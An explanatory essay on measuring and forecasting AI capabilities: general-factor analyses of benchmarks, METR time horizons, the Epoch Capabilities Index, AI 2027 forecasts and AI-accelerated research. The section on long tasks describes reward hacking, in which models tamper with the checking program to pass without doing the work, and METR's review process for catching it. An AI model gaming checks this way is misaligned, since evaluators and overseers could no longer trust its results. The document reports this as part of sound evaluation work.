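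Even if a single cause explained why some people are more able than others, we could not infer from it what happens when one person learns something. People with large vocabularies tend to be better at arithmetic, but memorising a dictionary does not improve a person's long division. The correlation between human abilities therefore gives forecasters little reason to expect that training a machine on one task will help it with another, and researchers have to study machines to find out.

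### The same statistics applied to models

In these studies, AI models take the place of people, and benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) take the place of mental tests. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) used models of the GPT-3 generation. Ilić and Gignac collected results for 3,862 models from a public website and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan and colleagues, 2024) studied models from 21 families, and *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (Epoch AI, 2025) covered newer and harder benchmarks.

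Several more analyses have appeared in 2026, including Krakauer's and a short one in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. The largest, Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, covers only models from before March 2025.

| Study | Models | Tests | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | 27 | 82% by three factors together |
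| Ilić and Gignac, 2023 | 591 | 12 | 66% by one factor |
| Ruan and colleagues, 2024 | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% by one component, about 97% by three |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Those with at least 8 scores | Drawn from a set of 39 | About half by one component |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, 2026 | 156 | 10 | 75% by one factor |
| Krakauer, 2026 | 19 | 5 | 90% by one component |
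| Kearns, 2026 | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of what the tests share, by the largest of five factors |

Models' abilities seem to correlate more strongly than people's. Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73. A separate analysis by Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories and 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category.

The percentages in the table are harder to compare. By the formula above, five tests that correlate as human tests do would give a first component of about 58%, so that is the figure to compare with Krakauer's 90%. The tests also overlap. In Ilić and Gignac's data, European and American history scores correlate at 0.97, and no test measures spatial ability. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models and found that answers to some questions agree more than a shared ability would explain.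 *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement about the number of factors mainly to narrow sets of tests and to each study examining a different generation of models.

In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found three factors in the abilities of language models, which were comprehension, reasoning, and skill at predicting raw text. This does not necessarily conflict with finding a single factor, because the three correlated with each other at between 0.22 and 0.51. Psychologists find something similar in people, with several broad abilities beneath a general one. The study had few models and its statistical fit was poor, but it included a direct hint that abilities do not always rise together. Models given extra training in following instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at predicting raw text (−0.50).

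Models' abilities also don't fall into the same groups as people's. Ilić and Gignac first tried to fit four groups taken from the standard theory of human abilities, but failed. They ended up with a general factor and one group that combined knowledge with reading.

### How size alone can produce a general factor

A general factor can appear even if the skills have nothing to do with each other. Suppose that developers train larger models on more Finnish and on more geometry, and that each model also has a little good or bad luck at each. Twelve models get these scores:

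| Size | Scores of the four models (Finnish, geometry) |
|---|---|
| Small | (15, 15), (15, 25), (25, 15), (25, 25) |
| Medium | (45, 45), (45, 55), (55, 45), (55, 55) |
| Large | (75, 75), (75, 85), (85, 75), (85, 85) |

Among models of the same size, the correlation is exactly zero, because the models that are better at Finnish are no more likely to be better at geometry. Now consider all twelve together. The average scores for the three sizes are 20, 50 and 80, which have a variance of 600. Luck adds a variance of 25 to each skill. Only the part due to size is common to both, so:

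correlation = 600 ÷ (600 + 25) = 0.96

One component then accounts for (1 + 0.96) ÷ 2 = 98% of the variation. Yet training a small model further on Finnish would not improve its performance in geometry.

Ruan and colleagues found that within a family of models trained in the same way, the general component rises almost linearly with the logarithm of training computation. Kearns found an average correlation of 0.64 among 19 sets of reasoning puzzles, which fell to 0.48 after he allowed for each model's number of parameters. So size explains some of the general factor, but not all. Parameter count is a crude measure of training, though, since two models of the same size may have learned from very different amounts of text. Allowing for a better measure might lower the correlation further.

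Kearns also argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for size, because it disappears in his statistical model, which includes size. His model instead splits most of the shared variation between two factors (41% and 36%). But his results indicate that the dominant factor disappears because the model also allows for the way scores flatten out near 0 and 100%. When he made that change alone, without including size, he got almost the same split.

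Release dates can inflate correlations in the same way. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task. When Krakauer removed the average yearly improvement from each benchmark, the share of variance explained by his first component fell from 90% to 77%, still well above the 58% for people. He also reports that the share fell to 64% once models trained for long reasoning arrived, but that figure comes from four models.

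Krakauer sees signs of specialisation beneath the general factor. After he subtracted it, the 10 remaining correlations averaged −0.24, and 7 of them were negative. Most of this results from the subtraction itself. If five tests have nearly equal weight in the general factor, the remainders of a model's five scores must add up to about zero, so a model that is above zero on one test has to be below it on others. The average correlation would be about −1 ÷ (5 − 1) = −0.25 even if the remainders were pure noise. The pattern may still reflect some specialisation, because competition mathematics and advanced science questions kept a positive correlation (0.59), as did school arithmetic and programming (0.53).

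### Two reasons why models improve at everything

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, so developers who improve that ability improve performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each one because customers want them all.

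Epoch AI's second component, the "Claudiness" of the title, is slight evidence for the contingent world. It was high for models that were good at operating computers and completing office tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on programming and on models that act for the user, and strength there had not made its models exceptional at mathematics. But the component was only borderline significant, and it mostly reflects one company's choices.

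For the next few years, it may not matter much which possibility is true, because a forecaster can expect the familiar abilities to rise together as long as developers keep paying for progress in every area. Ruan and colleagues used the first three components of weak models' scores to predict how stronger models would do at other tasks. They published some of these predictions in advance, and those predictions were accurate for models released in the following months.

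If the link between abilities is deep, skills that nobody trains for will improve anyway, but if it is contingent, they will improve only once developers work on them. Epoch AI suggests testing this with an unusual benchmark that developers have not prepared for, but outsiders don't know what a model was trained on, so they can't tell what would be unusual for it.

### A general factor does not make models even

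Suppose three models score 60, 75 and 90 at mathematics and 5, 10 and 15 at unfamiliar games. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, and a single component captures all of the variation. But all three models are far better at mathematics than at games, and an ordinary person might beat them all at the games and lose to them all at mathematics.

A forecaster can infer from a strong general factor that the better models are better at most things. But correlations ignore each test's average score, so the models' abilities can still be very uneven. To find out where models are ahead of people and where they are behind, researchers have to compare their scores with people's.

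### Scoring models against a theory of human abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues made this comparison in 2025 using ten areas of ability from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the standard account of human abilities based on factor analysis. They scored each area out of 10.

| Ability | Example | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Knowing what happens to a glass bottle that falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
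| Reading and writing | Understanding a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Algebra and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unstated rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Keeping track of a changing list of digits | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Remembering a new story | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
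| Visual processing | Noticing what is missing from a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Comparing two things quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Seven of the ten abilities improved between the two models and none got worse, but the gains ranged from one to seven points. Anyone who tracked only reasoning or mathematics would have greatly overestimated progress in memory.

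Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that scores 90% for speed gets nine points, even if it can't store memories at all. The weights do affect the total. If memory storage counted three times as much, GPT-5 would score 57 ÷ 120, or 48%, and if we left out hearing and speed, it would score 48 ÷ 80, or 60%. But GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 in every category, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead.

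*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits the test for using a list of abilities that psychologists settled beforehand, so a developer cannot pass by excelling only at a favourable subset. It also notes that the test measures how many areas a system covers but does not require its abilities to transfer to new conditions. The definition also leaves unclear whether it is enough for a system to do each thing when prompted.

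A more basic problem is that the ten abilities describe how people's scores group together, and models' scores group differently. Psychologists can test working memory by asking a person to repeat a list of digits, because people who do this well also tend to do well at other tasks that use working memory. Almost any computer can repeat a million digits, even if it can't do those other tasks. A short test that fairly samples a broad ability in people may therefore measure a much narrower one in a machine.

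### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel doubt that any choice of tests and weights would solve this. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, they define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. An intelligence is more general if it can achieve more kinds of goals in more kinds of environments. But there are an enormous number of both, and nobody has a principled way to list or weight them. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and an equally plausible one would give a very different number. People also fail in most environments and at most conceivable tasks. We can't detect electric fields in water, for example.

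Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence "familiar" or "strange" depending on how closely it resembles ours. A system can act as we do even if its internal processes are strange. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's, and AI is stranger than either because it has a different origin, structure and needs. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to combine superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make, sometimes within a single subject, as KataGo does at Go.

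This affects how much we can infer from a test result. Researchers have made image programs mislabel photographs by altering them in ways people cannot see, and some critics concluded that the programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that the programs respond consistently to real patterns in the images that people do not notice, and that nobody treats optical illusions as proof that people lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test is much weaker evidence about a model than about a person. Brooks gave a similar warning about single tasks.

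The case against a single scale is strongest when we compare a model with a person, and weaker when we compare people with each other or models with each other. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite the psychologist Howard Gardner's view that human skills correlate poorly, but the correlations are typically near 0.5, and abilities correlate even more strongly across models. A single number therefore ranks models fairly well, although it is a poor measure of how far apart they are. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that somebody who scores 6 out of 10 is not 50% better at mathematics than somebody who scores 4. In indices that combine many benchmarks, as in IQ, the size of each step depends on the statistician's assumptions, so such an index cannot show that AI is halfway to the human level.

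### The strongest models in 2026

Recent results show that the best models' abilities are still uneven and that the pattern can change quickly. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, has solved nearly all of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), it scored 97.6% on the 43 problems in the current version and then solved the last one that no AI had solved before. The best score on the original version was about 5% in July 2025.

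The same model did worse at ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal without instructions. People can solve all of them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports two scores from the same day, each with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the games. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view as it plays.

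The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to use for comparing models. The higher score is more relevant to what people can already do with Astra, since customers can also use helpful software. The gap of 37 points also shows that a weakness may come partly from the software used with a model. Before either result, the best score had risen from about 0.5% in March to 30% in July. ARC-AGI-3's designers had chosen tasks that were easy for people and hard for AI, so the low scores in March showed that such tasks existed, but not that they were typical or would stay hard.

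Models from other companies show a different contrast, between persuasion and research. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the scientists who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results, though two cases are a small sample. No single system produced all of these findings, so they describe the abilities of AI as a whole better than those of any one model.

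### Forecasting "all tasks" without a scale

A forecaster can accept that intelligence has no single scale and still predict when AI will do everything that experts can. The survey that Sarma and colleagues cite was about machines that outperform people at every task, a target that doesn't require weighting one task against another. The forecaster lists the tasks and sets an expert standard for each, and the target is reached when a machine has met them all. Strength at one task can't make up for weakness at another, so it doesn't matter how unusual the machine's mix of abilities is before then.

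Uneven progress affects the date at which machines match human experts. If machines reach expert level at five tasks in 2026, 2027, 2029, 2034 and 2045, they match experts at most of the tasks in 2029 and at all of them in 2045. By then, they may have been far ahead of people at the first task for almost two decades. The date for all the tasks is the date for the slowest one, so adding a task to the list can delay it but can't bring it forward.

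Chilson and Schwitzgebel could still ask who draws up the list. A forecaster can stipulate one, such as the tasks that people are paid to do today. But if a machine must do every task on the list, one odd failure could postpone the date indefinitely, even if it mattered to nobody. Definitions of superintelligence avoid this by saying "virtually all" tasks, but then forecasters can disagree about whether a remaining weakness is a harmless exception, unless they agree beforehand which tasks a machine may still fail.

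## Forecasts from measured trends and models of AI research

Forecasters can measure what AI models can do every few months and extend the trend, without needing a theory of how people think or a biological anchor. It is difficult to find a scale that lasts. Sarma and colleagues report that models often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years, after which the scores no longer show which model is better. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, addresses this by measuring the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. Epoch AI instead combines dozens of benchmarks into one index.

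### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method, which has six steps:

1. They assembled 170 tasks, nearly all from programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take people between one second and 30 hours. In a three-second task, the model has to say which of four files is a script. In an eight-hour task, it has to make a program for testing stock trades run much faster.
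2. Professionals with about five years' experience attempted the tasks against the clock. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, an average that one very slow attempt affects less.
3. Each model attempted each task about eight times, and a program marked each attempt as a success or a failure.
4. For each model, they fitted a curve that relates the probability of success to the logarithm of human time.
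5. They read off the length of task at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80%.
6. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against the models' release dates. A straight line on this scale means a constant doubling time.

The curve in the fourth step is:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *β* measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is 50%.

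The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports METR's first estimates of the model's time horizons: 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate and 27 minutes at 80%. These figures imply that *β* is about 0.58. The curve then gives Opus 4.5 a 71% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 33% chance of completing a 16-hour task.

These times measure difficulty, not how long the model works. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

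### The gap between 50% and 80%

Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. The gap was nearly elevenfold for Opus 4.5 and about tenfold for its successor, Opus 4.6, whose horizons were roughly 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%.

The philosopher Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) offers a simple model of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. If an AI has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of human work, its success rate halves each time the task gets longer by the length of its 50% horizon, and its 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon. The measured gaps are wider, so tasks of the same length must differ a good deal in how hard they are for an AI.

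In METR's data, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon of two hours is therefore an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success at a particular two-hour task may be much higher or lower. An employer who can learn which tasks a model handles will get a success rate well above 50%, but rerunning the model on a task it has failed often won't help.

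For work in which mistakes have serious consequences, even an 80% success rate is too low. If the curve fitted to Opus 4.5's results held for very short tasks, the model's 99% horizon would be about seven seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

### The measurements and two projections

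In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger set of 228 tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1, and remeasured 14 models. The table adds its later readings and the first model in the original series.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
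| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | |

In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake that had raised some of the recent values by up to 20%, so the January figures in the table are slightly too high.

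The horizon doubled every 196 days over the whole series, every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. To project it, we count the doublings between today's horizon and the target:

days needed = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which extends the same trend, counts a working month as 167 hours and a working year as 2,000. A working month is about 31 times Opus 4.5's starting figure of 320 minutes, or 5.0 doublings.

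| Target | Doublings needed | Date at 196 days | Date at 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working day (8 hours) | 0.6 | March 2026 | January 2026 |
| Working week (40 hours) | 2.9 | June 2027 | August 2026 |
| Working month (167 hours) | 5.0 | July 2028 | February 2027 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 8.6 | Mid-2030 | December 2027 |

The two published doubling times come from the same data, yet the dates for a working month are 17 months apart.

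Readings after January favour the faster trend, which implied 12 hours by March 2026 and 16 hours by the middle of April. The slower trend implied reaching those levels in July and October. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher wrote that the trend from 2019 to 2025 had pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and that forecasts made a month earlier already felt much too conservative. The faster trend's track record is short, covering two later models with wide margins of error, but many AI forecasts have no track record at all.

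### Long tasks and cheating

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. When a model succeeds at almost all of them, there are few failures from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. The lengths of long tasks are also less certain, because METR measured only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more by timing people, and the other lengths are estimates.

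Another problem is reward hacking, in which a model gets a passing mark without doing the work, for example by tampering with the program that checks its answer. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, language models and keyword searches flag suspicious attempts, and several people then review them and correct the marks. METR also removed or rewrote tasks that were easy to cheat on. A method that depends on automatic marking will probably need more of this checking as models get better at finding loopholes.

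*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presented a new set of METR's measurements. The set includes much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

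Such work lacks the quick, checkable results that training like AlphaZero's needs, so the trend may describe the kind of work that is easiest to train for. Kwa and colleagues found that models performed worse on "messier" tasks but improved at about the same rate on messy and tidy ones.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

METR measures tasks by how long people take to do them, so its measurements depend on which people it times, even though its method does not require machines to work as people do. On a small set of problems from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The models' results matched the contractors' times. A two-hour task in METR's set would therefore take a new employee roughly two hours, while someone who knows the project might need 10 or 20 minutes.

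A forecaster also has to assume that tasks which take people longer are harder for machines, and that this holds for tasks longer than any yet tested. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the assumption on METR's data. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from the models' results, then compared it with human time. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows whether difficulty also levels off, or rises more steeply, for tasks that take people between a week and a year.

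Outside software, the link between how long a task takes humans and whether AI succeeds at it can be much weaker. METR found little relation in tests of understanding videos. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the time-horizon method to areas such as driving and operating a computer. It found similar exponential growth, but the horizons varied greatly between areas.

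The doubling time is more trustworthy than the horizon of any single model. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis to allow for failed human attempts and uncertain times. The doubling times changed by less than 10%, while a consistent error in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. If every task takes half as long as METR estimates, each point on the graph moves down by the same distance and the slope stays the same. The slope would change if the error grew with task length, as it could if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people.

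### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index does without human times. It borrows a method from educational testing called item response theory, which estimates how able the students are and how hard the questions are from the same table of results. For each model and benchmark:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*a* × (*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores. If *a* is 0.1, a model with a capability of 140 should score 73% on an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 130 and 27% on a hard one with a difficulty of 150.

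Models do not all have to take the same benchmarks. If one model took the first and second benchmarks and a later one took the second and third, the second benchmark links them. The index can therefore continue after an old benchmark stops being useful.

The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. It estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI measured a rise of 16.4 points a year from August 2025 using its own version of the index.

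In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and technology investor Ramez Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five points on this index correspond to about one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or once every 4.3 months. The agreement with METR's recent figures is reassuring but not independent confirmation, because the rule was derived from the models METR had measured.

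A single score assumes that one quantity explains most of the differences between models. The strong general factor across models supports using a single score to rank them, but not to measure how far apart they are or how uneven each model's abilities are. The index also doesn't mark a human level. A forecaster who extends the line to 200 still has to find out what a model with that score could do.

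### Benchmarks and work inside the laboratories

OpenAI and Google have published success rates for tasks their own researchers gave to AI agents. The first two rows of this table give estimated success rates from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The last two rows are a rough calculation that treats the two groups as three-hour and six-hour tasks and fits METR's curve through them.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
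|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 54 minutes | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

These horizons are far shorter than METR's. Naam, who had more detailed data, puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. He calculates that projections from the index and METR's trend are 33 and 41 times too long. METR's own comparison found a factor of 5 to 18 between contractors and maintainers. This explains a good part of the gap, since a laboratory's researchers, like maintainers, know their code, but not all of it.

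Naam also argues that the gap is growing. The calculation supports him at 80% reliability, where the horizon barely moved in seven months. At 50%, it doubled about every five months, close to METR's pace. So the disagreement over whether real work follows the benchmark trend depends partly on how reliable the work has to be. The 80% figures are less certain because they lie well outside the range of tasks in the table. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed the tasks they give agents as the agents improved. If those tasks are now harder, the figures understate the progress.

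Agents' success depended as much on the type of task as on its length. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

### The AI Futures Project's dates

To turn a trend into a date for advanced AI, forecasters must decide what horizon is long enough and whether the trend will speed up or slow down. The AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, did both for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025. In the scenario, an AI company has a superhuman coder by March 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year. Kokotajlo's own median forecast was about a year later.

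The group gave substantial weight to the possibility that each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes *T* months, then:

time for *n* doublings = *T* × (1 − 0.9*ⁿ*) ÷ 0.1

Ten doublings take 6.5 × *T* instead of 10 × *T*, and twenty take 8.8 × *T* instead of 20 × *T*. The total never exceeds 10 × *T*, however many doublings there are, so the horizon becomes infinite on a definite date.

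One of the group's reasons was that, for people, the step from one-month to two-month projects seems smaller than the step from one-day to two-day projects. This is plausible for people, who learn as they go and remember what they did last week. For a model that cannot store new long-term memories, each doubling might get harder.

A physicist writing under the pseudonym titotal objected in June 2025 that neither data nor theory supported this curve. He also showed that the forecast hardly depended on how capable models were at the start. Under the formula, a model that starts ten doublings further back, with a horizon about a thousand times shorter, reaches the same point only 2.3 × *T* later.

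In December 2025 the group replaced its model. The new one forecasts when AI will reach the level of an automated coder, a system that could do all the coding at a leading AI company. It works roughly as follows:

1. It projects the computation that companies will have for training and for experiments, and the number of people they will employ.
2. It combines coding work with computation to estimate how many experiments researchers can run, and uses their "research taste", their skill at choosing experiments, to estimate how much they learn from each.
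3. That progress makes algorithms more efficient, with diminishing returns, and so raises effective computation.
4. Effective computation determines the time horizon, and the automated coder arrives when the horizon is long enough.
5. Before then, AI that does part of the coding already speeds up the second step.

The new model predicted full automation of coding about three years later than the old one did, mostly because its estimated speedup from partial automation was smaller. The new model relies on an estimate of the time horizon an AI needs to automate coding, rather than on a theory of intelligence, and no data can supply that estimate until an automated coder exists. METR also measures horizons on well-defined tasks that a program can score, so the group has to guess how much further an AI must improve to handle a company's real code.

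In February 2026 the group also graded its scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the predicted quantities was running at very roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the superhuman coder would arrive about 35 months after publication instead of 23, in March 2028.

Outsiders had started checking the scenario earlier. After tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5, another forum user pointed out that the scenario's curve reached four hours by the end of 2025. The best model that December managed 55 minutes. But Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview at about four hours in early 2026, so on this measure the scenario was only a few months too early. He nevertheless thinks the measure overestimates the length of real research tasks that models can complete by more than a factor of 100. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential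 RSI in 2027*, instead judged events to be several months ahead of the scenario, based on evidence about the speed of research. The scenario is hard to grade because it is early by one measure and late by another, and the group chose most of the quantities in its own review.

Sarma and colleagues want institutions independent of the forecasters to test such models. Some outside work exists, including a simplified version of the model by a METR researcher, which METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions. The simplified version makes the effect of each assumption easier to see.

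### When better AI speeds up AI research

Good's explosion argument left open whether each round of improvement would be smaller than the last. Davidson's models turn this into a question about one number. His 2023 model follows AI as it takes over a growing share of research tasks. The core of the feedback is easier to see once AI does all the research and the supply of chips is fixed. Let *S* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets from a given amount of computation, and let *R* be the amount of research under way:

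growth rate of *S* = *c* × *R* × *S*^(−1/*r*)

The constant *c* sets the overall pace. The last term represents the fact that good ideas get harder to find as software improves. The parameter *r* is the number of times efficiency doubles whenever the total research done so far doubles. If AI does the research, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so *R* rises in proportion to *S*:

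growth rate of *S* ∝ *S*^(1 − 1/*r*)

If *r* is above 1, the exponent is positive and progress speeds up. If *r* is below 1, progress slows down, even though machines do all the work. Suppose that the first doubling takes 12 months:

| *r* | Time for the first four doublings, in months | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | Speeds up until something else limits it |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Steady exponential growth |
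| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | Fades |

In 2025 Davidson and a colleague estimated *r* at about 1.2, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 3.6. If all values in that range are equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the chance that *r* exceeds 1 is about 58%. The evidence is poor because estimating *r* requires measuring both how fast algorithms improved and how much research went into them, and researchers have done this for only a few fields.

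The main objection is that research also needs computation for experiments. A million AI researchers who share the same chips would spend much of their time waiting for results. Suppose research depends equally on researchers and experiments, so *R* is proportional to the square root of each. With a fixed number of chips, doubling *S* then raises *R* by only 41%. The exponent becomes ½ − 1/*r*, and progress speeds up only if *r* is above 2. The obstacle is less severe if AI researchers can choose better experiments or learn as much from smaller ones.

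In this model, human intelligence matters only for estimating the date when AI can take over the researchers' work. A forecaster also needs *r* and some measure of how much experiments delay research.

### Measurements of AI-led research

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The company's own models made these ratings, and people still supervise the work. Benjamin Todd, whom Zvi quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's figures that Claude would lead the company's research in mid-2027 and that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year. Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasters who expect AGI to take a long time should reconsider once AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research.

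The share of research work that AI leads is a poor guide to how much AI speeds up research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). AI's help with the other 74% could speed up research more.

Employees' own estimates are much higher. In informal polls at Anthropic, users of its best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR gave these answers very little weight. METR (2026) had already criticised the company's use of a staff survey in a risk report, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and its own earlier research on how badly people answer such questions. In a 2025 experiment by METR, 16 experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them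 about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. They made the same kind of mistake as Nisbett and Wilson's participants, who misjudged what had influenced them. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, but that is no reason to think people now judge their effect better.

METR's most direct evidence comes from an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, the rate of improvement after October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The investigators were confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the increase.

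They attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace doubled from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Zvi reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a smaller speedup for the year, of 1.15 to 1.3 times.

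Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster (statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR also pointed out that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow during the comparison period.

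Anthropic's speed has other explanations. Naam notes that much of its public improvement came from catching up with the leading companies. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. The wider industry has accelerated less. OpenAI's 16.4 points a year is only 1.17 times Epoch AI's figure of 14, though the two figures come from different versions of the index. Companies' unreleased models may be further ahead than their public ones, in which case people who see only the public models would miss a recent acceleration.

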